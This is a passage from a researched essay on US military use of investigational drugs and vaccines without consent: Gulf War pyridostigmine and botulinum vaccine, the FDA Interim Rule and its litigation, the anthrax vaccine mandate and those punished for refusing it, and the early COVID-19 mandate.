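The evidence on safety looked better. Troops were to take 30 milligrams every eight hours, or 90 a day, while patients with myasthenia gravis often took 900 or more a day. The committee's staff replied that a dose can be safe for a patient and dangerous for a healthy person, as with insulin. The Pentagon's researchers had been cautious. In August 1990 they planned an urgent study of how the drug affected vision in four men, excluding anyone with asthma, ulcers, or heart, liver or kidney disease, and arranged for the volunteers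 to stay in hospital between tests. In an earlier study of 28 Air Force pilots, one stopped breathing 91 minutes after taking a third tablet, although a test dose had caused no trouble.

Some former aircrew told the committee that in the 1980s the Air Force ordered them to take the pills as part of a study. Pilots who reported side effects could lose their flight pay, and some said colleagues quietly skipped the pills. According to the study's records, the pilots came off flying duty and gave informed consent, but the records include no consent form. If the pilots were right, the study would have made the drug look safer than it was.

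The botulinum vaccine had no licence for any use, though laboratory workers had taken it for years as an investigational product. It was designed to protect against five of the seven known botulinum toxins, but potency tests suggested that it would fail against two of those five. It required three injections, at zero, two and twelve weeks, and recipients usually had no detectable antibodies after the second injection. The stock available in 1990 was nearly twenty years old.

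### The Pentagon's request

*The History of the Interim Rule*, a chapter of a study by the RAND research organisation, uses minutes and letters to trace the negotiations. Enrique Mendez, the Pentagon's senior health official, decided to act only with the FDA's agreement, though he could have argued that a law written for commercial medicines did not bind an army preparing for chemical war.

On 30 August 1990, four weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Pentagon officials asked the FDA for relief from the consent requirement. FDA officials answered that export rules, which did not require consent, might cover drugs used overseas, but that vaccinating troops before they left the United States would require a new regulation.

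The next obstacle was a 1972 law, 10 U.S.C. 980, which barred the Pentagon from spending money on human research without consent. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the law did not apply because the aim was to protect troops, not to learn about the drugs. Unlike the commander who treated the Desert Rock exercise as training, the Pentagon had to justify to an outside agency its claim that this was not research. The FDA would not let the Pentagon use the FDA's existing rules for treating patients with unapproved drugs, but agreed to write a new rule.

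In a letter of 30 October, Mendez wrote that the Pentagon believed strongly in informed consent in peacetime, "but military combat is different". Mendez argued that if nerve gas threatened a soldier's life, a commander could not defer to the soldier's preference about a treatment that might also protect the unit and the mission. The commander also could not excuse the soldier from the mission, or defensibly send the soldier into danger unprotected.

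This argument is strong if the treatment works. A soldier disabled by gas needs others to carry and treat them, so refusing a good antidote endangers other people too. But a soldier who knew that the pill might weaken the antidotes to sarin would have had a medical reason to refuse it. On Pfaff's account, compulsion is also easier to defend when a protective drug carries a similar risk for everyone. The studies of pyridostigmine had excluded people with asthma and other conditions, and nearly all had excluded women, so nobody knew whether the risks were similar.

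### The Interim Rule and the waivers

On 21 December 1990 the FDA issued a regulation known as the Interim Rule. It allowed the head of the agency to decide that obtaining informed consent from military personnel was "not feasible" in a specific operation involving combat or the immediate threat of it. The Pentagon had to justify each request in writing and show that a review board had approved using the drug without consent. The FDA could agree only if no satisfactory alternative existed and withholding the drug would be against the troops' best interests. It also had to consider what information the troops would receive. A waiver of consent lasted at most a year.

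The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets doctors skip consent for an investigational drug when obtaining it is "not feasible." According to the D.C. Circuit's *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991), the FDA's existing regulation confined this exception to patients who were physically or mentally unable to consent and whose legal representatives could not be reached in time. Soldiers in Saudi Arabia that December were awake, competent and able to read a leaflet, so asking for their consent was difficult at most. Mendez's letter had called it unacceptable to let soldiers refuse, and the Interim Rule stretched "not feasible" to cover that objection.

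The Pentagon asked for waivers for both products on 28 December. RAND's history dates both approvals to 8 January 1991, while the appeals court gives 31 December and 8 January. FDA reviewers conceded that they had "less than full certainty" about whether pyridostigmine would work in people, but thought it reasonable to extrapolate from monkeys and other animals. They also noticed that Army manuals implied human studies had proved the drug effective, and the Pentagon added an information sheet that correctly said the evidence came from animals.

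The reviewers may not have had all the relevant evidence. Sidney Wolfe, in *Statement on Petition to Repeal DOD/FDA Regulation*, accused the Pentagon of hiding the pill's problem with nerve agents other than soman. Wolfe directed health research at Public Citizen, the advocacy group whose lawyers challenged the rule in court. The Pentagon's request had described the benefit against soman and left out sarin and VX, although Army scientists had told a conference in August 1990 that the pill reduced protection against VX. The accusation is therefore well supported for VX, but for sarin it rests on an inference. A journal received the Army's paper on 11 February 1991, and Wolfe reasoned that the work must have been finished by the end of 1990. That is likely, but it does not prove that the officials who wrote the request knew of the results.

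### Doe v. Sullivan

On 11 January 1991, six days before the air war began, a serviceman in Saudi Arabia sued under the name John Doe to stop the Pentagon from giving troops unapproved drugs without their consent. Doe was trying to prevent an injury, while the *Feres* doctrine limits claims for compensation after one has occurred.

Judge Stanley Harris of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991), twenty days later. He treated the choice of drugs for combat as a military decision, which the Constitution leaves to the President and Congress and which courts are not competent to review.

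Harris added that Doe would have lost anyway. Doe had argued that giving people an investigational drug was research, particularly since the Pentagon was supposed to collect data on how well it worked. Harris replied that the "primary purpose of administering the drugs is military, not scientific", and that collecting information along the way did not turn a strategic decision into an experiment. Doe had also argued that asking troops for consent was feasible. Harris held that the FDA did not have to read "not feasible" as "impossible", and that the court should defer to any reading that was not arbitrary or plainly contrary to the statute. Finally, Doe had argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process protects people from experimental treatment without consent. Harris accepted that Doe had such an interest but thought the need to protect other troops and accomplish the mission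 outweighed it.

The appeals court ruled in July 1991, after the war and the waivers had ended. Clarence Thomas, then a judge on that court, thought the case was moot. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for herself and Patricia Wald, disagreed because the rule was still in force and another war might also end before a court could decide. She also rejected the idea that judges had to stay out of the dispute, because Doe was asking whether a civilian agency had acted within its powers, which is an ordinary question for a court, and not asking for review of a military order.

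The court then held that the FDA had acted within its authority and that the rule violated neither the research law nor the Constitution. Doe lost again, but the decision left later service members able to challenge such a rule in court. It came too late to affect what happened in the Gulf, and the judges considered only the rule as written, not whether the Pentagon had kept its promises.

### Orders and information in the field

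The pills came in packs of 21, enough for a week. In its guidance, the Army told senior commanders to reconsider after three days whether troops should keep taking them, and advised against continuing past 21 days without a thorough review. In practice, local unit commanders made the decision. Robert Belihar, the chief medical officer of Central Command, which ran the war, later said that such a decision could not be passed up and down the chain of command during a battle.

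The best figures on side effects come from the XVIII Airborne Corps, which told 41,650 soldiers to start taking the drug when the war began. About 34,000 of them took it for six or seven days. Roughly half had side effects, mainly stomach trouble and frequent urination, but the corps recorded only 483 clinic or aid-station visits because of the drug, about one for every 86 soldiers. Medical officers supplied these numbers, which leave out soldiers who didn't report their symptoms, but most soldiers seem to have tolerated a week of the pills without needing a doctor.

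Some service members became ill after taking the nerve-agent pills. Carol Picou, an Army nurse, told the Senate Committee's staff that she had incontinence, drooling and blurred vision, which grew worse an hour after each pill and stopped when she skipped one. Her commanding officer ordered her to continue and watched her swallow the pills. Neil Tetzlaff, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, began vomiting on the flight to Saudi Arabia and eventually needed emergency surgery. His doctor had told him to keep taking the pills, apparently unaware that they could cause nausea and vomiting. The staff chose which cases to present, but these two illustrate why information still matters when consent has been waived. If soldiers and doctors know the side effects, soldiers can report them and doctors can stop the drug.

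The FDA had agreed to the pyridostigmine waiver on the promise that all military personnel would be given information about the drug's risks and benefits. In a Pentagon survey after the war, 16 of 23 medical personnel said the troops in their care had received no information about side effects. By 1997 the Pentagon had admitted that in most cases the information had not reached individual service members. It blamed the short time between the waiver and the start of the war, which was only nine days. But the Army had been studying the drug as a protection against nerve gas since the 1980s and could have prepared a leaflet much earlier.

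### How many troops took the pills

Published estimates of how many troops took pyridostigmine range from about 250,000 to more than 460,000. The highest comes from the Pentagon, which told the Senate Committee that all 696,562 US troops in the war had received the pills and about two-thirds, or some 464,000, had taken them. The committee's staff report includes that statement but elsewhere puts the number at about 400,000. Wolfe says 600,000 troops were issued the pills and 400,000 took them, but the second figure comes from the Senate hearings, so it is not independent support.

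According to RAND's history, "over 250,000" people used the pills, and the claim that nearly every US soldier received them later turned out to be wrong. This undermines the highest figure, two-thirds of the 696,562 Americans who served in the operation, which is too high if many of them never received a pack. The lower figure is safer, but it is a minimum. Soldiers took the tablets themselves and nobody recorded it, so no later count can establish how many used them.

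Some soldiers also skipped pills they had been ordered to take. Among 73 veterans who told the committee's staff that they had taken pyridostigmine, 14 had not taken all the doses they were supposed to. Some feared that the drug was making them ill and could get no answers. Skipping a pill in secret was easier than openly refusing it, but it left commanders believing that these soldiers had protection they lacked.

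### The 88% figure

The FDA had waived consent for the botulinum vaccine, but Central Command made it voluntary and did not tell the Pentagon until after the fighting stopped. Belihar explained that there was not enough vaccine for everyone, so there was little point in making it compulsory. The Pentagon later also cited a lack of intelligence about who was most at risk and concern about rumours after a press report on "experimental vaccines".

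Yet the vaccine is often cited as a case of compulsion. Wolfendale and Clarke (2008), in *Paternalism, Consent, and the Use of Experimental Drugs in the Military*, cite a law review article by C. A. Milner when they write that 88% of the US troops who took it reported that they had not been told it was optional. The same figure appears in the Senate staff's report, but there it describes only 17 people, the number who had received the vaccine among the 150 Gulf War veterans the staff interviewed. Fifteen of those 17 said they had been told they could not refuse, which is different from not being told the vaccine was optional.

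That is a more serious complaint than the later version suggests. Forgetting to mention that an injection is optional is careless, but a medic who says it is compulsory has either given a false answer or followed an order that Central Command had already withdrawn. The Pentagon admitted that some units might have kept to the original, compulsory plan.

The survey is good evidence that some troops received the vaccine under orders, but very poor evidence of how many. Seventeen people are too few to represent 8,000. Even if the staff had picked them at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about 64% to 98%. The full sample of 150 was not typical of the force either. Ninety-one per cent had been ill since returning from the Gulf, and 20% were women, compared with about 7% of the troops who took pyridostigmine. Veterans who believe that the military made them ill may remember an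 order more readily than an offer, and the interviews took place about three years after the war.

Central Command's change of plan also undermined the waiver. The FDA had accepted that consent for the vaccine was not feasible in this war, but commanders in the war zone then decided to ask for it. The FDA's *Letter from Department of Health and Human Services to Edward D. Martin* (1997), addressed to the Pentagon's acting health chief, questioned whether the conditions for the waiver had ever existed. If they had not, the Pentagon would have needed a signed consent form from everyone who received the vaccine. It had produced a sample form but could not find any of the signed originals.

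The vaccine probably protected hardly anyone. Most injections began on 23 January 1991, a week into the air war, and the fighting ended before anybody was due for a third dose. The FDA finished its own safety tests on the ageing stock on 24 January.

### Missing records

The plan for the botulinum vaccine required medical staff to enter every dose in the recipient's permanent record. They did not, because the military had classified which units received the vaccine. Belihar explained that the pattern of vaccinations might have revealed how commanders intended to use those units. Some shot cards recorded only "vaccine A" or "vaccine B". The FDA also found that the doses given and returned did not add up to the number shipped.

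Secrecy also affected medical care. Many of the veterans interviewed by the Senate Committee's staff recalled being ordered, under threat of punishment, not to discuss their vaccinations with anyone, even medical staff treating a reaction. Veterans who could not show what they had been given would later find it hard to prove that it had made them ill.

The Pentagon did little better when it tried to count side effects from pyridostigmine. After the war the Army sent questionnaires to 42 hospital units and received 23 replies. It asked how many people each hospital had been medically responsible for, but most of those that answered gave only the number of medical staff, so nobody could work out how common the side effects were.

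### Gulf War illness

After the war, many veterans developed fatigue, rashes, memory loss and joint pain that doctors could not explain. Pyridostigmine was an obvious suspect because so many troops had taken it and it acts on the nervous system.

In 1993, James Moss, a scientist at the US Department of Agriculture, found that the insect repellent DEET was almost seven times as toxic to cockroaches when combined with pyridostigmine, and that pyridostigmine was four times as toxic when combined with DEET. Troops in the Gulf used DEET and other pesticides heavily. The experiment suggested a mechanism worth testing in people, but doses that kill insects are weak evidence about long illnesses in humans.

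Later reviews disagreed about pyridostigmine. In 2008 a federal advisory committee on Gulf War veterans' illnesses concluded that pyridostigmine and pesticides were causes of the condition. Panels of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, judged the human evidence insufficient to establish whether pyridostigmine causes lasting illness. *Related Issues*, a Pentagon web page, reported no established connection between the vaccines and the unexplained illnesses, but noted that research continued.

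More recent research has linked veterans' illness to nerve gas itself. A team led by Robert Haley reported in 2022 that the link between hearing nerve-gas alarms and later illness was stronger in veterans whose genes made them less able to break down sarin. This strengthens the evidence that sarin contributed, but it doesn't rule out pyridostigmine. Troops presumably took the pills most faithfully when they feared gas, so the effects of the two exposures are hard to separate.

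A large part of the difficulty is that records are missing, so researchers usually have to ask veterans what they took years ago. Ill veterans have more reason than healthy ones to search their memories for a cause, which could make a harmless drug look harmful. But if healthy and ill veterans alike misremember how many pills they took, researchers could miss a real effect. Pyridostigmine therefore remains a plausible but unproven contributor to the illness in some veterans.

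### From the FDA to the President

A presidential committee concluded in 1996 that the Pentagon and the FDA had deliberated carefully before issuing the Interim Rule, but it criticised the records and the lack of follow-up. That year, Public Citizen and two veterans' groups petitioned the FDA to repeal the rule. The FDA asked for public comments in 1997 and received 134. Of these, 119 called for revoking the rule and two, including one from the Pentagon, called for keeping it unchanged.

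By then, the Army's conduct in Bosnia had given the FDA another reason for doubt. The Army had offered troops an investigational vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection, and this time had asked for their consent. But 141 of the 588 people known to have received the vaccine had no record of it in their permanent files. A briefing for troops also described the vaccine as "very safe and very effective", which researchers should not tell people who are deciding whether to take an investigational vaccine. In its 1997 letter, the FDA told the Pentagon that it lacked confidence in the military's ability to meet its obligations when using such products.

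Congress amended 10 U.S.C. 1107, the section of military law on investigational drugs, in a law that took effect in October 1998. Under the amendment, only the President can waive the requirement that service members consent to an unapproved drug in a particular military operation. The President may do so if obtaining consent is not feasible, is contrary to the members' best interests, or is not in the interests of national security. The President must apply the FDA's standards to the first two grounds, but the law sets no such standards for national security, the ground most open to interpretation.

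Executive Order 13139, which President Clinton signed on 30 September 1999, sets out how the Secretary of Defense must ask for a waiver. Five days later, the FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999) revoked the Interim Rule and replaced it with stricter criteria for the President to apply. Before taking the drug, troops must now receive a written sheet explaining that it is investigational, why they are getting it, and what side effects it may have, including those from combining it with other drugs. The Pentagon must also train medical staff and recipients, and publish a notice of each waiver in the *Federal Register*.

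As written, these rules address most of what went wrong in the Gulf. No president is publicly known to have used the waiver, so nobody has tested whether the military could deliver the sheets and keep the records in the weeks before a war. The law's most effective safeguard may be that a president who has to sign personally for an unapproved drug takes the blame if it harms people.

FDA approval removes the need for a waiver of consent. In 1999 the agency also proposed to accept animal evidence for drugs against lethal poisons when testing on people would be unethical, and in 2003 it approved pyridostigmine against soman on that basis. Since then commanders have not needed a waiver to order troops to take the pill against soman, although it is the same drug troops took in 1991. Whether a service member can refuse a product therefore depends heavily on whether it counts as approved for the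 threat in question. In *Bates v Rumsfeld*, Sonnie Bates and Captain John Buck asked a court to declare that the military's anthrax vaccine was investigational, or at least unapproved for its intended use.

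## The anthrax vaccine order and the soldiers who refused

The dispute that Bates and Buck took to court began on 15 December 1997, when the Pentagon announced that it would vaccinate all US military personnel against anthrax. It did not ask for their consent, because it regarded the vaccine as an ordinary licensed product. Critics replied that regulators had licensed it against anthrax caught through the skin, but the troops were getting it to protect them against inhaled spores. If the critics were right, 10 U.S.C. 1107 gave every service member a right to refuse unless the President waived it.

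According to *Service Member Resistance to the Department of Defense Anthrax Vaccine Immunization Program* (Allison, 2002), a US Army War College paper, Defense Secretary William Cohen first set four conditions for the program. These included more testing, a system for tracking doses and an independent medical review. In May 1998 he declared that the Pentagon had met them all. Each person needed six injections over 18 months and then a yearly booster. The vaccine was scarce, so troops bound for Southwest Asia and Korea were vaccinated first.

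### Did the licence cover inhaled anthrax?

The National Institutes of Health had licensed the vaccine in 1970. The best evidence for it came from a 1950s trial at four mills that processed imported goat hair. About 40% of some 1,200 workers received the vaccine. Of the 26 people who caught anthrax, 21 had received no vaccine, four had received only some of their injections and one had received them all. The researchers calculated that the vaccine gave 93% protection against anthrax of the skin. But Black (2007) points out in *Informed Consent in the Military* that only five of the cases were inhaled anthrax. That is too few to measure protection against that form.

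In 1985 a panel reviewing old licences for the FDA recommended classifying the vaccine as safe and effective, but found its efficacy against inhaled anthrax "not well documented". The FDA published the recommendation as a proposed rule but did not finalise it for 18 years. The vaccine's label did not specify a route of infection, so the Pentagon took the licence to cover inhaled anthrax. Critics cited federal labelling rules, which forbid even implied claims about a drug without substantial evidence.

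Some of the military's own documents supported the critics. Sullivan (2003), in *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld*, quotes a plan the Army sent to the manufacturer in October 1995 that described the vaccine as "not licensed for aerosol exposure expected in a biological warfare environment". A year later the manufacturer applied to the FDA to study it as an investigational product, partly to add inhaled anthrax to the label. In March 1997 a Pentagon official asked whether the FDA objected to reading the existing licence as covering inhaled anthrax. A senior FDA official replied, "I believe your interpretation is not inconsistent with the current label."

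For the next six years, the Pentagon's authority to vaccinate people without their consent rested largely on that letter and an unspecific label. Neither could help a soldier decide whether the injection was worth having. The Pentagon would have needed consent only if the vaccine were unlicensed, even though a licensed vaccine can have serious side effects and an unlicensed one can be harmless.

### The case for vaccinating everyone

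The threat was serious. When spores escaped from a Soviet laboratory at Sverdlovsk in 1979, 68 of the 79 people known to have caught anthrax died. General John Keane, the Army's vice chief of staff, said commanders had a "moral obligation" to protect their troops, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. On its website, the programme compared the order to being told to put on body armour, and warned that anyone who disobeyed would endanger their unit and its mission.

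Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so vaccinating one soldier does not stop the next from catching it. The case for protecting the unit is therefore the same one the Pentagon had made for the nerve-agent pills, and it also depends on the product working. In the animal studies that Allison reviews, 62 of 65 vaccinated monkeys survived inhaled anthrax, while all 18 unvaccinated ones died. Vaccinated rabbits did equally well, but at most 26% of vaccinated guinea pigs survived. Monkeys are the better guide to people, so the Pentagon had good reason to expect some protection. The comparison between the vaccine and body armour is weaker, because a soldier can take armour off at the end of the day.

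The reported rate of side effects from the vaccine depends on what is counted. The package insert originally gave a rate of 0.2%, which the manufacturer later revised to between 5% and 35%. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that 85% of the vaccinated reservists it surveyed had some reaction and 24% had one beyond the injection site, such as fever or fatigue. Serious reactions were much rarer. The government reported 105 to Sullivan's court, among more than 830,000 recipients, or about one in 7,900. That figure may be too low because doctors and patients don't report every illness, but the vaccine didn't necessarily cause the illnesses that were reported.

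In 2002 a Pentagon-funded study by the Institute of Medicine concluded that the vaccine was safe and effective. On this evidence, it often made people feel ill for a short time but seldom did serious harm. However, the original insert was badly wrong about the milder reactions, and people who find out that it was wrong about fevers may doubt what it says about rarer dangers.

In November 1999, FDA inspectors found 30 deficiencies at the only plant licensed to make the vaccine, and the resulting shortage forced the Pentagon to shrink the programme until 2002. The following February, the House Committee on Government Reform (2000) called the compulsory, force-wide programme "unrealistic". It wanted the Pentagon to make the vaccine voluntary until a better one was ready.

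### What refusal cost

Commanders first sent people who refused the vaccine to education and counselling. Keane said this ensured they were "making an informed decision", although refusing was unlawful.

Jeffrey Bettendorf, an Air Force mechanic in California, brought two thick binders of research to a meeting with his commander. In Air Force Times' *Troops who refused anthrax vaccine paid a high price* (2021), Bettendorf recalls that the commander did not look at the binders, threatened him with loss of rank, fines and extra duty, and sent him to a psychiatrist. The Air Force demoted him and discharged him in 1999. A few colleagues who had taken the vaccine told him they wished they had refused but had feared the consequences.

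On Okinawa, eight Marines from one battalion refused the vaccine. Six accepted punishment without a trial, while Private First Class Vitalino Arroyo and Lance Corporal Jason Stonewall asked for courts-martial. In January 2001 Arroyo received 105 days' confinement and an $1,800 fine, and Stonewall received 90 days and forfeited $1,500 in pay. Both lost rank. David Ponder, a Navy construction worker tried on the island that month, received 60 days. All three said they had researched the vaccine on the internet and decided it was unsafe. Stars and Stripes reported that none of them had to take it after the trials because the military had run short of doses. The shortage weakens the claim that these injections were urgent, though a commander would answer that the men were punished for disobedience.

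Nobody kept a complete count of refusals. The Pentagon estimated about 350 between 1998 and 2000 and reported at least three dozen courts-martial. Allison found estimates ranging from 200 to 600 refusals.

Congress required an annual count of people who lost their military careers this way. Winkenwerder (2004), in *Separations Resulting from Refusal to Particpate in the Anthrax Vaccine Program*, a letter from the Pentagon's senior health official, reported 109 separations in 2000, about one for every thousand people vaccinated that year. There were two in 2001, one in 2002 and, after a correction, 27 in 2003. Winkenwerder (2005), in *Separtions Resulting from Refusing to Participate in the Anthrax Vaccine Program*, added ten for 2004, for a total of 149.

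That total excludes 1998 and 1999, so it doesn't count Bettendorf. It also excludes people who resigned before anyone could punish them. All but four of the 109 people separated in 2000 were enlisted, and some officers could leave more easily. Captain Thomas Rempfer, a prominent critic, left the Connecticut Air National Guard over the vaccine and continued his career in the Air Force Reserve, retiring as a lieutenant colonel.

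The Navy also dismissed two civilian seamen who refused the vaccine aboard a naval ship, and a federal appeals court upheld both dismissals in *Mazares v. Navy*. Australia, by contrast, reportedly recalled more than 40 soldiers who had refused the vaccine around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but did not discipline them. The recall kept the unvaccinated soldiers away from the danger.

### Why military courts did not weigh the science

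Christopher Washington, a young airman, took five of the six injections without objection. In December 1999, while deployed in Saudi Arabia, he declined the last one. His commander cut his rank to the lowest grade, then ordered him again in January to take the vaccine. Washington refused, and a court-martial sentenced him to two months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge.

Washington's lawyers wanted to present evidence that the vaccine was unsafe and ineffective, but the trial judge excluded it. Writing for the highest military appeals court in *United States v. Washington*, Effron (2002) explained that because the defence had expressly accepted that the order was lawful, the only excuses left for disobeying it were duress and necessity. Duress requires an unlawful threat from another person, and necessity, if military law recognises it at all, requires a danger from natural forces.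 A vaccination under a lawful order fits neither definition, so the evidence was irrelevant, however strong.

Effron also reasoned, more broadly, that service members accept the risk of being killed while following orders. If a reasonable fear of injury excused disobedience, commanders could not rely on anyone to enter combat or even take part in dangerous training. He allowed that a court might excuse disobedience in an unusual case where the duty was mundane and the threat of death or grave injury was clear and immediate. He thought defending troops against a biological weapon was not mundane, even if Washington's figures on side effects were right.

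This argument explains why a soldier cannot demand a trial of the evidence behind every order. But it assumes that the order was lawful, and the court did not decide whether the vaccine programme was lawful. Washington was also a poor test case, because a lower court had found substantial evidence that his real motive was to go home and run his trucking business.

Andrew Kisala, an Army specialist at Fort Bragg who refused the order in August 2000, did challenge it. He argued that the vaccine was investigational and that he therefore had a right to refuse it. Gierke (2006), writing for the same court in *U.S. v. Kisala*, rejected the argument. An order is presumed lawful, so Kisala had to prove otherwise, and the court's deference to the FDA made his burden "particularly high". The agency had never suspended or revoked the 1970 licence, and Kisala had not shown that the agency was wrong.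 The court upheld his sentence of 30 days' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge.

### Doe v. Rumsfeld

A civilian judge had accepted much the same argument by the time Kisala lost. In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, six anonymous service members and civilian contract employees sued the Pentagon and the FDA. All six had orders to take the vaccine, and three had already obeyed.

Judge Emmet Sullivan of the federal district court in Washington held that the suit could go ahead because the plaintiffs wanted to stop a practice rather than win damages. He noted that a soldier who doubts an order can obey it and then sue, or disobey it and dispute it at a court-martial. Because the vaccine course has six injections, a soldier who takes the first and then sues may still be able to prevent the later ones.

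On 22 December 2003 Sullivan barred the Pentagon from vaccinating service members without their consent. He agreed that courts should defer to the FDA, but found no formal FDA decision to defer to, since the 1997 letter expressed only one official's opinion. He therefore examined the evidence himself. The 1985 panel had found too little data on inhaled anthrax, no human study had supplied the missing data, the 1996 application was still open, and the Army had once described the vaccine as unlicensed for this purpose. Sullivan concluded that the vaccine was investigational and unapproved for its intended use. He added that the President could waive the consent requirement if asking for consent would endanger the troops.

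Sullivan would not let the Pentagon rely on an approval that the FDA had never formally stated, but the military court, considering the same licence, required Kisala to show that the approval did not apply before he could disobey.

Eight days after the injunction, the FDA announced a final rule declaring the vaccine safe and effective against all forms of anthrax. Sullivan (2004), in *Doe v. Rumsfeld*, called the timing "arguably highly suspicious", but the FDA had now made a formal decision. On 7 January 2004 he suspended the injunction for everyone except the six plaintiffs, and compulsory vaccination resumed.

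Compulsory vaccination stopped again on 27 October 2004, when Sullivan cancelled the FDA's rule. The FDA had last invited public comments on the proposed rule in the mid-1980s and had received four, none about anthrax. CIDRAP News' *Court ruling again stops anthrax shots for US soldiers* (2004) reports Sullivan's finding that the agency had since relied on newer research without letting the public respond to it. He declared it illegal to vaccinate any personnel without their consent or a waiver signed by the President. He ruled on procedure and did not find that the vaccine was dangerous or ineffective.

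The Pentagon then sought a new kind of permission, an emergency use authorization. Under a 2004 law, the Secretary of Defense could determine that a military emergency, or significant potential for one, existed because of a heightened risk of attack with a weapon such as anthrax. The health secretary could then declare an emergency, which allowed the FDA to authorize an unapproved product. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, requested the authorization in December 2004, citing classified intelligence, and the FDA issued it on 27 January 2005.

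Sullivan changed the injunction in April to permit vaccination under the authorization, but only on a voluntary basis. A separate statute, 10 U.S.C. 1107a, now governs products given to service members under such authorizations. Recipients must normally be told that they may accept or refuse. Only the President can waive that condition for the armed forces, by determining in writing that complying would not be in the interests of national security.

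### Half refused when refusal was free

Clinics began giving the voluntary injections on 19 May 2005. Troops received a leaflet that warned of a possible attack but also disclosed preliminary evidence linking the vaccine to birth defects. *Half of U.S. Military Personnel Refuse Anthrax Shot* (Ruppe, 2005) reported that by early July the military had offered the vaccine to about 14,000 people and roughly 7,000 had refused. Acceptance stayed close to half after these first months. It was slightly more than half the following January, after 81,000 people had taken the vaccine (Schogol, 2006, *Over half of troops have taken anthrax vaccine since April '05*), and still around 50% in October 2006, according to the U.S. Marine Corps.

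Hardly anyone refused the vaccine when ordered to take it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sailors Punished Over Anthrax Shots* put the figures for March 1999 at about 100 refusals and 218,000 people vaccinated, a compliance rate above 99.9%. If the true number of refusals was ten times higher, compliance would still have been about 99.5%. The newspaper described the 218,000 as having "consented", but the voluntary period suggests that a large share of them would have declined if they could.

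The comparison is an imperfect natural experiment because more than the penalty changed. A judge had declared the compulsory programme illegal, and newspapers had covered the dispute for years. By 2005 American inspectors had concluded that Iraq no longer had biological weapons. Some people may not have bothered with an optional injection. William Winkenwerder, the Pentagon's health chief, argued that service members expect an important vaccine to be compulsory. If so, making this one voluntary would have made it seem less important.

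Colonel John Grabenstein, who ran the military's vaccine agency, noticed that people who had already had anthrax injections were more likely to accept the vaccine than newcomers were. Acceptance among people deciding for the first time was therefore probably below the overall figure.

British experience suggests that the American result did not depend on Sullivan's rulings or on the failure to find Iraqi weapons. Britain offered its troops the vaccine voluntarily before the invasion of Iraq, when its government was insisting that the Iraqi threat was real and no American judge had yet ruled. In February 2003 official figures showed that as many as 49% of the 20,000 people offered the vaccine had not accepted it. A later estimate put refusals at a third of the roughly 45,000 personnel involved in the invasion.

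American reservists had also signalled reluctance much earlier. In a GAO survey of 828 Guard and Reserve aircrew, 65% gave the compulsory programme little or no support, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Anthrax Issue* (2000). Aircrew could oppose the programme without refusing the injection, and part-time aircrew are not typical of the force, but the survey makes it harder to believe that near-total compliance in those years reflected equally wide support.

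These figures show that far more people took the vaccine when ordered to, but not who was right about it. Winkenwerder wanted to make it compulsory again because, he said in *Pentagon to resume forced anthrax vaccine program* (2006), 50% acceptance was too low and had left US forces unprepared for a biological attack.

### Compulsion and the search for redress

After inviting comments, the FDA issued a new order on 19 December 2005 that again classified the vaccine as safe and effective. This automatically ended Sullivan's injunction, which he had written to last only until the agency properly classified the vaccine. In February 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed the Pentagon's appeal as moot and declined to decide whether the 1970 licence had covered inhaled anthrax.

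The armed services let people refuse for several more months. On 16 October 2006 the Pentagon announced that the vaccine would again be compulsory, mainly for troops assigned to the Middle East or Korea and for units that defend the United States against biological attack. Casscells (2009), in *Separations as a Result of Refusing to Participate in the Anthrax Vaccination*, reports that the number of people vaccinated rose from 61,731 in 2006 to 323,810 in 2007. Between 2005 and 2009, only one person, a sailor in 2008, was separated from the military for refusing. Casscells's letter describes the vaccine as voluntary in 2008, which conflicts with the policy the Pentagon had announced.

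Sullivan's rulings did little to help people punished under the earlier orders. Federal judges mostly rejected their claims, following the military appeals court. Boards that correct military records also denied many of them relief. When Air Force Times asked in 2021, the services could confirm only two successful cases, both involving Marines.

One was James Muhammad, a sergeant who had applied to become an officer and pilot. He refused the vaccine on religious grounds and pleaded guilty at a court-martial in 2003. He served part of a 60-day sentence, then lost his house while waiting without pay for his appeal. When Sullivan stopped the programme, Muhammad checked the mailbox every day for a letter calling him back to duty. In late 2019 a board restored his rank and benefits, and the Marine Corps finalised his honourable discharge.

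## The COVID-19 vaccine mandate and its reversal

Less than two years after a board restored Muhammad's rank, the Pentagon ordered its entire force to take a COVID-19 vaccine. This time it waited for the FDA to approve a vaccine before ordering it. Even so, it discharged more than fifty times as many people for refusing as it had for refusing the anthrax vaccine between 2000 and 2004. A later administration called the policy a mistake and invited the people discharged under it to return.

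### From offer to order

The vaccines became available in December 2020 under emergency use authorizations, so service members could refuse them unless the President waived that right, and President Biden never did. In February 2021 Major General Jeff Taliaferro told Congress that about a third of the troops offered a dose were turning it down. By August more than 70% of active-duty troops had received at least one dose.

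The FDA fully approved Pfizer's vaccine on 23 August 2021. The next day Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the services to start vaccinating everyone, including the National Guard and Reserve. By the time the mandate ended, 98% of active-duty soldiers and about 99% of active-duty sailors, airmen and Marines had taken the vaccine, according to *Pentagon Drops Flu Vaccine Requirement For U.S. Military*, an April 2026 news report.

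The order doesn't explain the whole increase, because voluntary uptake was still rising that summer as the Delta variant spread. But the vaccination rate among young American civilians stayed far below 98%. Up to a quarter of active-duty troops took their first dose only after refusing had become an offence, and many of them would probably have declined if they could.

### The label on the vial

The FDA approved Pfizer's vaccine under the brand name Comirnaty. Military clinics mostly had vials shipped under the emergency authorization, with a different label. The FDA said that the two products had the same formulation and that doctors could use them interchangeably, but also that they were "legally distinct".

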